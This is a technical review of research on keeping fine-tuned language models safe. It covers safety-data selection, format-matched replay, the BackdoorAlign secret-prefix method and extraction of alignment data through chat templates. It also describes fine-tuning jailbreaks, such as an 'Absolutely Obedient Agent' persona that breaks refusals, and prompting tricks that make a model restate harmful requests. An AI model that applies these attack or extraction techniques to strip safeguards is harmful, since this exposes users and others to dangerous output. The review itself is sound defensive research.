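BeaverTails contains 333,963 question-and-answer pairs, each labeled separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a classification dataset. Such a dataset may be bad for training a model to imitate its answers. Answers labeled harmless include refusals, but also answers that engage with a harmful request without doing obvious damage.

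In one pair that Zhang and colleagues print, the question is how to slip an insect into someone's food. The supposedly safe answer rambles about a friend who enjoys eating bugs, then starts to explain how to get the friend to try a new one. The model itself had refused the same question, so training on this pair teaches it to comply where it used to refuse. Even a modest share of such pairs could badly weaken a model's refusals, since a run on grade-school math included about 72 safety examples, and ten harmful examples were enough to break a Qwen model's refusals in *RefusalGuard*.

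Pham and colleagues took harmful BeaverTails questions whose answers were labeled unsafe and had GPT-4o mini replace each answer with a refusal, which produced about 3,000 examples for roughly 70 cents. Models trained with these refusals had a lower ASR at every sample size than models trained with BeaverTails pairs labeled safe. The two datasets differ in their questions as well as their answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answers, but it suggests that the questions are usable.

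Aegis also has examples that weaken safety. When Zhang and colleagues chose its longest responses instead of random ones, Llama3's ASR rose to 53.7%. The preference for long responses comes from general instruction tuning, where it can improve results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it fails here because refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens, so extra length adds little. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not such a high ASR. A likelier reason is that refusals tend to be short, so the longest responses are mostly answers that engage with the request.

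### Sorting by behavior and harm category

Pham and colleagues used a classifier called WildGuard to sort safety examples by whether the request is harmful and whether the response refuses it. Their source was a set of 2,483 examples that Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues had created for *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. These are examples of the four combinations:

| Request | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
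| Harmful | Refusal | Declines to outline how to steal from Starbucks |
| Harmful | Safe answer | Discusses religious customs that some people consider intolerable |
| Harmless | Refusal | Warns that robbery is illegal when asked to research Kentucky's robbery laws |
| Harmless | Answer | Offers to demonstrate cooking and asks which dish |

The labels are rough, since few people would call the question about religious customs harmful, but the response type still mattered. Pham and colleagues added 50 examples of one type at a time to 20,000 Alpaca examples, and repeated this with ten random draws. Refusals of harmful requests consistently reduced harmful output the most, and the models stayed about as helpful.

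They also tried to cover more kinds of harm by having a language model label each example with one or more harm categories, then drawing equally from every category. The table compares random selection, balanced selection, and balanced selection restricted to refusals of harmful requests. The figures are ASR in percent on adversarially modified requests from SALAD-Bench. Without safety examples, ASR was about 58%.

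| Safety examples | Random | Balanced | Balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 37.1 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

Selection helped most with 100 or 150 examples and made little difference by 500. Interpolating between the table's rows suggests that 150 balanced refusals work about as well as 200 random examples. Needing 50 fewer examples is useful if an expert must review each one, but a trainer with plenty of good examples could add 50 more instead.

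Pham and colleagues report up to 41% less harmfulness from 0.05% more data. The 41% matches a fall in their harm score from 2.37 to 1.39, on a scale from 0 to 4, after they added 100 examples to 20,000. That is 0.5% more data, ten times the stated share, so their headline figure makes the saving in data look larger than it was.

Another reason the gains were modest is that Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues had built their dataset for safety training, so even a random sample was fairly good. Selection helps more when the dataset is noisy.

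### Examples the model gets wrong

Zhang and colleagues argue that a safety example is most useful when it teaches something the model lacks. To test this, they gave each model harmful prompts from Aegis and labeled a prompt easy if the model refused it and hard if the model answered it unsafely. They paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, so that differences in the reference answers couldn't affect the result. In all three models, fine-tuning with hard examples led to a lower ASR than fine-tuning with easy ones.

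One would expect this from the gradients, since training on a refusal barely changes the weights if the model already refuses the prompt, but changes them much more if the model would have answered it.

A split into easy and hard treats a model that gives a vague warning the same as one that gives detailed instructions, or the same as one that refuses outright. Zhang and colleagues' selection method, DataRx, uses a finer scale based on the model's internal states. It starts with 100 harmful requests answered by refusals and 100 answered by compliance, five of each from 20 categories of harm. At each layer l, it averages the model's internal states for the refusals to get a refusal center, C_r, and does the same for the compliant answers to get a compliance center, C_c. Any request and response, together written d, then gets a score at that layer:

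$$s^l(d)=\cos\big(h^l(d),C_r^l\big)-\cos\big(h^l(d),C_c^l\big)$$

Here h^l(d) is the internal state at the end of the response. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and falls as they diverge, so a positive score means that the response looks more like a refusal. The overall refusal score averages over all L layers:

$$R(d)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}s^l(d)$$

For each candidate prompt x, the model generates its own answer, y_own. DataRx compares it with the dataset's reference answer, y_ref:

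$$\text{gap}(x)=R(x,y_{\text{ref}})-R(x,y_{\text{own}})$$

The trainer keeps the candidates with the largest gaps. Suppose a model has three layers, and a reference refusal has a cosine of 0.80 with the refusal center at the first layer and 0.70 with the compliance center. Its score at that layer is 0.10. The table gives worked examples for three candidates, using invented numbers.

| Candidate | Reference scores by layer | R | Own-answer scores by layer | R | Gap |
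|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference refuses, model complies | 0.10, 0.16, 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.05, −0.12, −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Both refuse | 0.11, 0.17, 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12, 0.18, 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Reference complies, model refuses | −0.08, −0.14, −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.12, 0.18, 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.26 |

DataRx would select the first candidate. The second would teach the model little, and the third would teach it to comply. The real insect example had a gap of −0.27, which put it near the bottom of the ranking.

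A large gap doesn't always mean the model's own answer was dangerous. One of the highest-ranked examples, with a gap of 0.24, asks how to deface Mount Rushmore. Zhang and colleagues describe the model's answer as containing harmful suggestions, but the excerpt they print says that defacing the monument is a bad idea and illegal. An example seems to score higher when it replaces a long warning with a flat refusal. This may be one reason why lower ASR generally came with more refusals of harmless requests in their tests.

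### How well the ranking works

The next table compares selection rules with one safety example per hundred task examples. The figures are ASR in percent, averaged over the seven tasks. "Balanced refusals" is Pham and colleagues' rule, and "typical refusals" is their variant that selects the refusals closest to the center of each harm category.

| Rule | Llama3, Aegis | Llama3, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5, Aegis | Qwen2.5, BeaverTails | Mistral, Aegis | Mistral, BeaverTails |
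|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety examples | 20.2 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| Random | 7.5 | 59.2 | 13.8 | 50.1 | 37.8 | 88.3 |
| Longest responses | 53.7 | 50.2 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 83.1 | 86.4 |
| Balanced refusals | 6.0 | 27.9 | 5.7 | 22.7 | 32.9 | 71.7 |
| Typical refusals | 6.8 | 31.1 | 7.7 | 27.7 | 32.7 | 69.4 |
| DataRx | 4.3 | 13.7 | 4.6 | 12.3 | 30.0 | 62.4 |

DataRx had the lowest average in every column. Its lead over random selection comes from both its ranking and its restriction to refusals of harmful requests. For Llama3 with BeaverTails, balanced refusals achieved about two-thirds of DataRx's improvement over random selection. But the model was still less safe than with no safety examples, so keeping only responses that a classifier labeled as refusals was not enough to make BeaverTails useful.

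Comparing the reference answer with the model's own answer also helped. Zhang and colleagues tested the 100 top-ranked examples, ranking candidates either by the gap between the two answers or by the reference answer's refusal score alone. Using the gap lowered Llama3's ASR from 3.4% to 0.7% with Aegis and from 6.7% to 3.2% with BeaverTails. Mistral's ASR with BeaverTails fell proportionally less, from 45.4% to 40.2%.

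The dataset the examples came from mattered more than how they were ranked. For all three models, random examples from Aegis gave a lower attack success rate (ASR) than balanced refusals from BeaverTails. For Llama3 and Mistral, they also gave a lower ASR than the examples DataRx picked from BeaverTails.

### Hard examples or broad coverage

With Aegis, DataRx led balanced refusals by one to three points, which is little evidence that hard examples are better than broad coverage. Zhang and colleagues give only one figure per setting, so chance could account for some of the lead. For Llama3, two-thirds of the lead came from the coding task. With BeaverTails, the lead was 9 to 14 points, but DataRx also screened out bad answers in that setting.

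Choosing examples by difficulty carries a further risk when difficulty is measured by loss. An aligned model gives low probability, and therefore high loss, both to refusals it has not learned and to bad answers it has learned to avoid. The insect example would look valuable by this measure, although DataRx ranks it near the bottom. A trainer who selects by loss needs to check the answers first.

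With a reliable set of safe answers, selecting by loss can help somewhat. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, choose safety examples that have a high loss and also conflict with what the model is currently learning. They score safety example j as

$$a_j=\ell_j-\kappa\,\cos(g_j,g_{\text{task}})$$

where ℓ_j is the loss on the example, g_j its gradient, g_task the gradient of the task data, and κ the weight on conflict. The score rises when the two gradients point in opposite directions. After each pass through the task data, the method selects the top 10% again, since a different part of the model's safe behavior may now be under pressure.

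One experiment compared ways of choosing the safety examples while holding the choice of task examples fixed. The task data was RedOrca, about a fifth of which consists of potentially unsafe conversations. The safety score is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's response to that of an ordinarily fine-tuned model. The score was 80.8% with random safety examples. Selecting for difficulty alone, by taking the highest-loss examples, raised it only two points, to 82.9%. Selecting the examples most in conflict with the average task gradient gave 84.5%, and combining loss with conflict and updating the selection gave 88.0%.

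The best evidence that safety examples should cover a wide range of harms comes from the SPARD experiments. Chen and colleagues first chose safety examples by their similarity to the fine-tuning data, which was grade-school math with added harmful examples. The attack success rate fell from 68.8% with the least similar safety examples to 11.4% with fairly similar ones, but rose again to 16.6% with the most similar. They attribute the rise to redundancy among the most similar examples, which covered only a narrow range of harms.

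SPARD therefore favors sets of examples that are both relevant and different from one another. Its probability of choosing a set C is proportional to

$$\Big(\prod_{i\in C}q_i^{2\beta}\Big)\det(L_C)$$

where q_i is the similarity of example i to its closest match in the fine-tuning data and β sets how much this relevance counts. L_C is a table of the similarities between the chosen examples, and its determinant shrinks when they resemble one another. For two examples with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². Two near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.95 get a factor of about 0.10, and two examples with a similarity of 0.5 get 0.75. With equal relevance, SPARD is therefore almost eight times as likely to choose the more varied pair.

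With the same training schedule, random safety examples gave an average ASR of 15.9%, the most relevant ones 16.5%, and the relevant and varied ones 9.5%. Choosing examples for relevance alone was no better than choosing them at random. These results may not carry over to harmless task data, such as ordinary math problems. The harmful examples came from the same datasets as the safety examples, so a safety example could be relevant by closely matching an attack, and harmless data contains no attacks to match.

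The argument for hard examples also depends on the goal of replay. Teaching the model to refuse prompts it used to answer helps if the goal is to make it as safe as possible. But if the goal is to preserve existing behavior, the prompts at risk are those the model already refuses, and a set of hard examples contains none of them. Hard examples can still protect those refusals, because training on one refusal tends to strengthen others. Attack success rate (ASR) doesn't distinguish between gaining new refusals and keeping old ones, so a model that learns 20 new refusals and loses 10 old ones has a lower ASR even though replay failed to preserve some of its behavior.

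Fang and colleagues' equal mix of difficult and easy examples is a reasonable compromise, since a random sample of their data would have contained few difficult ones. One could also rank examples by DataRx's gap within each harm category, which would prevent one kind of harm from filling the whole set. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Pham and colleagues tested that combination.

### Learning which task examples to keep

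A trainer can also use safety examples to decide which task examples to keep. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn a weight for every task example by solving two nested problems:

$$\min_{\omega}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^*(\omega);z_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;z_j)$$

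SEAL gives each of N task examples z_j a weight σ_j(ω), and chooses the weights so that a model fine-tuned on the weighted examples has a low loss on M safe examples. This is a bilevel optimization problem. Solving it exactly would mean fine-tuning the model again for every change in the weights, so SEAL updates the model and the weights together. It lowers a task example's weight when a model trained on both kinds of data fits that example worse than one trained on task data alone. The trainer then fine-tunes on the examples with the highest weights.

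Shen and colleagues tested this on RedOrca, keeping 80% of the data. On harmful prompts, a judge preferred the SEAL version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the ordinarily fine-tuned one 69.3% of the time. The win rate was 56.3% when they kept a random 80%, and 64.5% when they kept all the data and added 2% to 3% safety examples. When they both filtered the task data and added safety examples, it rose to 77.3%, so the two methods can complement each other.

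SEAL helps little when the task data has no bad examples to remove. With harmless task data, its win rate averaged 51.5% over three tests, where 50% means no difference, compared with 50.8% for random selection. Even with RedOrca, much of the benefit can come from training on less data. On Merlinite-7B, keeping a random 20% of the data improved safety by 15.2 points, slightly more than keeping the 20% that SEAL ranked highest.

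The learned weights can also concentrate on too few examples. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, found that SEAL gave 42% of the total weight to 5% of the RedOrca examples. Most of the others had weights close to zero, which made their ranking unreliable. Shi and colleagues added a penalty for uneven weights, and the share of the top 5% fell to 13%.

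Their method, S-BDS, also comes closer to choosing examples for replay. They used it to find safe medical answers in a pool of 25,000, of which 5,000 were original answers rated high-risk. Each selection method kept 80% of the pool. After training on the S-BDS selection, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered safely 69.3% of the time, compared with 64.7% for SEAL, 62.9% for random selection and 57.3% for the whole pool. Random selection improved safety by more than five points even though dropping a random fifth should not change the quality of the data. With only one random seed, it is hard to know how much of S-BDS's 4.6-point lead over SEAL is real. The test also favored selection because the share of examples to drop matched the share known to be high-risk.

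Other methods use different signals to filter task data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* drops task examples with large gradients and needs no curated safety data. DataShield, described in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), ranks task examples by how far they move the model's internal state toward compliance.

### The cost of scoring

The fastest methods add only minutes to fine-tuning. On one GPU, SPARD took 3.4 minutes to compute the similarities and a fraction of a second to choose the examples, before a training run of more than four hours. Balancing harm categories requires a language model to label each example once, and the labels can be reused for any model. DataRx has to generate an answer to every candidate prompt and repeat this for each new model, because the gap depends on that model's own answers.

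Gradient-based selection takes longer because it continues during training. The method in *Two to Tango* took 34% longer than ordinary fine-tuning. SEAL took 14 to 20 hours to learn its weights with a smaller model, while fine-tuning Merlinite on all the data took 16 hours. A trainer can reuse SEAL's ranking for other models trained on the same data, but a fine-tuning service that receives a new dataset from every customer would have to learn new weights each time.

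## Matching safety examples to the format of the new task

Public safety datasets consist mostly of plain questions answered with refusals in ordinary sentences. A customer's task data may instead consist of multiple-choice questions, functions to complete or records in a fixed template. Plain safety examples may then teach the model to refuse harmful requests written as plain questions without changing how it responds to harmful requests in the task's format.

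### How format can separate the two kinds of data

If 9,900 task examples all begin with the same template and 100 safety examples do not, a model could fit both sets by answering everything inside the template and refusing harmful requests outside it. Its loss would be low, but it would answer harmful requests typed into the template. If the safety examples also used the template, this rule would fail on all 100 of them, and the model would have to consider the content of each request.

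An aligned model already refuses requests in many formats, so it won't necessarily learn the narrower rule. But the format of the fine-tuning data can by itself make a model much less safe. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, took 100 harmless Alpaca examples, added a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that renamed the model "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and began each answer with a promise to obey. Training on these examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 3.3% to 89.5%, and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 48.7%.

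### Rewriting the safety examples

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Do as I Do (Safely)* (2025), which is to rewrite the safety examples in the format and style of the task data. Here is an invented example for a multiple-choice task:

| Version | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Before | How can I get into my neighbor's email account? | I can't help with getting into someone else's account. |
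| After | Question: Which is the best way to get into a neighbor's email account without permission? A. Guess the password. B. Trick the neighbor into revealing it. C. Borrow the neighbor's phone. Answer with one letter. | I can't help with getting into someone else's account. |

The rewritten prompt asks for a single letter, as the task data does, but the right response is still a refusal.

Eiras and colleagues were mainly concerned with malicious customers of a fine-tuning service. They showed that such a customer could subtly restructure almost any task dataset to make the model much more dangerous, while the data still looked innocent and taught the task reasonably well. Mixing in safety examples rewritten to match the task's format restored safety better than existing methods did, with similar task performance.

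Zhang and colleagues later tested the method, under the name Paraphrase, on harmless task data. They had Llama 2 13B rewrite the safety examples for each task, and used one for every hundred task examples. The table gives the ASR in percent with examples from Aegis, the better of their two safety datasets. The multiple-choice rows are averages over three tasks, and the math rows are averages over two.

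| Model | Task data | No safety examples | Random Aegis | Rewritten Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Multiple choice | 17.6 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama3-8B | Math | 23.2 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama3-8B | Code | 28.5 | 21.8 | 21.5 |
| Llama3-8B | Translation | 14.0 | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Multiple choice | 19.7 | 15.3 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 18.4 | 15.1 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 20.7 | 3.2 | 18.6 |
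| Qwen2.5-7B | Translation | 16.9 | 17.0 | 16.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Multiple choice | 75.8 | 21.3 | 9.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Math | 87.3 | 26.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Code | 81.9 | 80.7 | 83.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Translation | 67.5 | 66.7 | 64.5 |

Rewriting cut the ASR by more than a third on multiple choice and math for every model, and on Qwen2.5 it made the difference between a small benefit and a large one. It did almost nothing for translation or code. (Qwen2.5's 3.2% with random examples on code is probably a fluke, since the other ways of choosing or rewriting Aegis examples gave between 12.9% and 26.6%.)

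Unmodified Aegis examples removed most of the ASR for Llama3 and Mistral on multiple choice, even though that format looks very different from a plain question. They lowered it far less for the same two models on code and translation, where answers are written out in full, as refusals are. These results don't fit the simple idea that plain refusals fail when the task has an unusual format.

Answer length may explain more than format does. When training averages the loss over tokens, long task answers dilute short refusals. With one 30-token refusal per hundred task examples, the weight λ on the safety loss is 0.06 if the task answers are 5 tokens long, but only 0.001 if they are 300. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but a trainer could by giving the safety loss a fixed weight.

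Rewriting the examples from BeaverTails, the dataset that had made models less safe, lowered the average ASR to 20.5% for Llama3, 17.7% for Qwen2.5 and 72.6% for Mistral. For Llama3 and Qwen2.5, that is about the same as using no safety examples. The improvement over the original examples probably has little to do with format, because the problem with BeaverTails was its answers, and a model asked to rewrite an example may replace a bad answer with a better one. This could also explain some of the gain with Aegis, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of matching the format.

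All of these figures also come from standard sets of harmful requests, which are not written in the format of the task. The case for rewriting is strongest for harmful requests that do use that format, and the comparison leaves those out. (Some researchers have approached the same problem from the other side, by changing the prompt template between training and deployment.)

The two papers disagree about how much ordinary customers need protecting. Eiras and colleagues concluded that people who fine-tune on a well-defined task without bad intentions are unlikely to end up with a harmful model. Zhang and colleagues dispute this and suggest that earlier work used safer models and lower learning rates. The results for Mistral support Zhang and colleagues, but Mistral was already unsafe before fine-tuning.

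Safety examples can match the subject of the task as well as its format. Shi and colleagues combined their selected medical answers with safe answers that clinicians had checked, and varied the weight of this set against unscreened medical data. Moderate weights made the model safer for patients without reducing its medical ability, but larger weights reduced that ability. It makes sense that moderate weights preserved it, because a safe answer about drug doses also teaches some medicine, unlike a refusal to explain lock-picking.

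### Plain refusals for code models

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, protected models that write code with only eight safety examples, none of them adapted to code. Their method, SafeHold, uses eight harmful prompts picked at random from the first 30 in a public list, all paired with the same two-sentence refusal. Each update uses one example from the customer and all eight safety examples:

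$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 0.6\cdot\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\Vert\,q_i) + L_{\text{refusal}}$$

Here p_i is the model's current distribution over the first token of its response to prompt i, and q_i is the aligned model's distribution over that token, recorded before training. The middle term therefore works like Dark Experience Replay, but applies only to the first token instead of the whole response. L_refusal is the ordinary loss on the full refusal.

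Tian and colleagues included the full refusal because a model can begin to refuse and then comply. After they fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful code, its initial refusal probability was above 0.9 for 32 of 110 test requests, but it still produced harmful content for 22 of those 32. The opening of a response evidently matters less after this kind of training than the experiments on shallow alignment suggest.

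SafeHold lowered the average attack success rate from 95.1% to 23.1% when five models were trained on 300 harmful examples and then asked for malicious code. The protected models also solved 10 percentage points more of the problems in a standard programming test than the unprotected ones, and they refused only 2.7% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

SafeHold succeeded with plain refusals, but it gave them far more weight than Zhang and colleagues did. It averages the refusal loss separately, so long task answers can't dilute it, and counts it as much as the loss on the customer's example. The main training data was also general harmful instructions, not code, so it looked fairly similar to the safety examples. No one has tested how well eight plain refusals would work alongside thousands of harmless programming exercises.

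### Giving safety examples a secret prefix

Rewriting removes differences in format between safety and task data. In 2024, Wang, Li and colleagues instead deliberately made the safety examples recognizable. Their method, often called BackdoorAlign, trains the model to behave safely when a trigger appears. It adapts backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears.

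The company running the fine-tuning service generates a secret string of 150 random tokens and puts it before the system prompt of every safety example. It leaves the customer's data unchanged. Once the model is deployed, the company adds the same string to every conversation, hidden from the customer.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples and 11 safety examples, one for each category of harm. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrase.

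| Safety examples | Prefix in use | Llama-2 ASR (%) | GPT-3.5 ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | No | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| None | No | 94.9 | 75.6 |
| 11 plain | No | 34.9 | 60.0 |
| 11 plain | Yes | 33.1 | – |
| 11 with prefix | No | 26.2 | – |
| 11 with prefix | Yes | 3.6 | 14.9 |

The prefix has no effect on a model that wasn't trained with it, so the random text alone doesn't cause refusals. Training with the prefix helps because the 11 refusals would otherwise contradict the 100 harmful answers to similar questions. The model can fit both sets by learning to refuse when the prefix is present and comply when it is absent.

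Ordinary prompts worked slightly less well as the secret string. Llama 2's default system prompt gave an ASR of 7.6%, and a safety prompt written by GPT-4 gave 7.3%. The choice of safety examples mattered more. The ASR was 7.6% with eleven examples drawn at random, but 20.7% when a model wrote the questions.

The prefix also helped when most of the data was harmless. After fine-tuning on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, the ASR was 72.0% without safety examples, 22.6% with plain ones and 10.6% with prefixed ones. The quality of the summaries barely changed. When the data contained only dialogue summaries, adding 55 prefixed examples lowered the ASR from 6.6% to 0.7%, but Wang and colleagues did not test 55 plain examples, which might have done as well.

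BackdoorAlign works only if the company controls both training and deployment. Anyone who has the weights can leave out the prefix, and the model then answers about a quarter of harmful requests. The prefix also has to stay secret, because a customer who knew it could include it in harmful training examples and break its association with refusal. BackdoorAlign may also cause over-refusal, because the prefix appears only with harmful requests during training but with every request in deployment. General benchmark scores did not drop much, but those benchmarks do not include harmless requests that sound harmful.

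### When similarity makes alignment more fragile

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model keeps its alignment less well when its original alignment data resembled the later task. One might expect the opposite if safety examples should resemble the task data.

They aligned the base version of Llama-2-7B themselves so that they could control the data, which consisted of 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails with answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each later task, they selected the 5,000 examples most similar to the task data, the 5,000 least similar, or a random 5,000. They measured similarity by comparing a model's internal state at the end of each response. They then fine-tuned each aligned model on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of dialogue summaries. In some runs, they also added safety examples to the task data, either plain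 or with a secret prefix, as in BackdoorAlign. The figures are the percentage of unsafe responses.

| Task | Safety examples added | Most similar | Random | Least similar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | None | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| Alpaca | Plain, 3% | 27.7 | 23.0 | 17.3 | 21.7 |
| Alpaca | Prefixed, 1% | 14.7 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| SAMSum | None | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
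| SAMSum | Plain, 3% | 4.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| SAMSum | Prefixed, 1% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The models aligned on the least similar data were the safest of the three in every row, but most of the differences are small. Without replay, using all the alignment data helped more than choosing the least similar part of it. The pattern also reversed in one test with harmful task data, where the least similar data produced a less safe model than the most similar data (69.7% against 67.0%).

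Hsiung and colleagues emphasize a 10.33-point gap, which they found, for example, when they trained a 13-billion-parameter model on SAMSum. Part of it may have existed before fine-tuning, when models aligned on similar data already gave unsafe responses 16.7% of the time on average, compared with 10.3% for those aligned on dissimilar data.

They think this happens because similar data uses the same internal pathways, so fine-tuning on the task mostly changes the weights that produce safe behavior and overwrites that behavior. To test this, they tracked models during training on harmful examples. After 15 steps, 83.3% of responses were unsafe for the model aligned on the most similar data, compared with 78.0% for the model aligned on the least similar. This is consistent with overwriting, but the most similar examples also resemble one another more, so they may cover fewer kinds of request,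 which could have the same effect.

The warning about similarity applies to alignment data that the model saw earlier and no longer trains on, so it does not conflict with format matching. When the task resembles that data, fine-tuning is more likely to change the weights that both rely on, and nothing counteracts the change. During replay, the safety examples are still in the training mixture, so when the task weakens refusal in its own format, safety examples in that format push the same weights back.

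The SAMSum rows also show that plain safety examples can work well when the task looks different from them. Adding 3% plain safety examples cut the share of unsafe responses from 36.7% to 3.3% in the model with random alignment data. On Alpaca, the same percentage left the share at 23.0%, even though Alpaca is about three times as large and so had about three times as many safety examples. A dialogue to summarize is easier to tell apart from a harmful question than an everyday instruction is, so the model can learn to summarize and still refuse the question.

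This suggests keeping some safety examples plain, to protect against ordinary harmful requests, and rewriting others to cover harmful requests in the task's format. Rewriting all of them could leave the safety data too narrow. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Hsiung and colleagues tried such a mixture.

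## Generating replay data when the original alignment data is unavailable

Most people who fine-tune a released model cannot replay the examples used to align it, because developers rarely publish them. Of the four open-weight models that Fang and colleagues tested, only OLMo 2 came with its training data. Developers have a commercial reason to keep such data private, since it is a significant competitive asset, according to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025). Public safety datasets can be used instead, but some of them, such as BeaverTails, can leave a model less safe than no safety data at all. The model itself is another possible source, because it learned from the missing examples and can often write text that resembles them.

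### Self-Synthesized Rehearsal

Deep generative replay and LAMOL both trained a network to generate old examples. Self-Synthesized Rehearsal (SSR), the method in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, doesn't need this training. It first prompts a model with two example tasks and their answers to write another of the same kind. SSR uses the model from before the sequence of new tasks for this step, because fine-tuning on specific tasks tends to weaken a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt.

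The base model's answers are often unreliable, so the trainer keeps only the prompts and has the latest model answer them. This step would matter a great deal for alignment, because an unaligned base model may follow a harmful question with a harmful answer, which is then replaced with the aligned model's answer. Finally, the trainer sorts the examples into 20 clusters by meaning and keeps those near the center of each, which gives a varied set with few unusual examples.

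In one test, Llama-2-7B learned five tasks in sequence, from 2,000 examples each. The score measures overlap with reference answers, averaged over all the tasks and three task orders. The model scored 19.0 without rehearsal, 49.7 when it rehearsed 1% of the real old examples, 50.3 with 10%, and 52.2 with SSR. It scored 53.1 when trained on all five tasks together. The ranking was the same with ten tasks.

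Surprisingly, synthetic examples did better than real ones. Rehearsing them probably disturbed the latest model less than rehearsing reference answers would have, because it had written the synthetic answers itself. SSR still needed some real data, since its demonstrations came from 1% of the original examples. Someone without any alignment data would have to write the demonstrations by hand. The tasks were also ordinary ones, such as question answering and translation, so the scores don't measure refusals.

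### Extracting alignment data through the chat template

A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed format, the chat template, in which special markers show where the user's and the model's turns begin. Developers usually introduce these markers only in post-training, so a model associates them with the kind of text it saw there. Magpie, a method that Xu and colleagues published in 2024, uses this association. The trainer gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continues the text by writing a plausible user request and then an answer to it.

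Xu and colleagues suspected that some of these conversations came straight from the training data. To check this, Barbero and colleagues sampled a million texts from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and searched the 939,000 examples used in its supervised fine-tuning for the closest match to each. They scored the similarity of each pair, up to a maximum of 1, using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

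One generated math problem had a similarity score of 0.986 with a real example, differing only in the wrong answer options. A character-by-character comparison gave the same pair 0.699, too low for the usual definition of memorized text. Barbero and colleagues estimate that such comparisons miss at least nine-tenths of what a model can reproduce. The template also seems to help modestly, as the average best match was 0.892 with the user marker and 0.857 with only the general start-of-text marker.

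Barbero and colleagues then trained the base version of OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples, filtered with Gemini 2.5, and compared it with a copy trained on the real data. The model trained on extracted data scored higher on grade-school math (78.5% against 73.8%), about the same on general knowledge, and lower on harder math (17.1% against 20.8%). It also scored lower on a test of following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). They suspect that the model that produced the extracted data had written too few examples of that kind.

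The same problem could easily affect safety data. Sampling favors the text a model is most likely to produce, and Barbero and colleagues found that examples resembling many others in the training data were the most likely to reappear. Refusals about unusual harms are already rare, and the Barbero method gives the trainer no way to request them. Magpie can steer the topic through the system prompt, but Fang and colleagues point out that OLMo 2 and Mistral don't have one. Both methods also require control of the template, which commercial services normally don't allow.

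### Asking a model what it refused

Fang and colleagues built GR-SAP to get around these limits. In an ordinary user message, the trainer tells the model that it refused a specific request because of concerns about a topic such as human trafficking, and asks it to repeat the request and explain why it refused. The trainer also writes the start of the model's reply, which agrees and ends with an open quotation mark, so the easiest continuation is a harmful request. The trainer samples 512 of these requests for each of 38 topics.

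Many of the requests are unusable, and GR-SAP applies three filters to them:

- **Perplexity.** A small language model measures how predictable each request is. The trainer drops the most and least predictable 5%, which tend to be trivial or garbled.
- **Duplication.** If the embeddings of two requests have a similarity above 0.85, only one stays.
- **Relevance.** A request goes if its similarity to the topic keyword is below 0.5.

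The model then answers the remaining requests as if a user had sent them, and the classifier WildGuard checks the answers. Some are unsafe. When asked for a passage ridiculing somebody, for example, Mistral wrote an attack on a "Mr. Foolishman". For each flagged answer, the trainer resends the request with a note that it is harmful and that the model should refuse, then replaces the old answer with the new one. Generating and processing the data takes about 13 minutes per model on one GPU, and the data can be reused for any number of later tasks.

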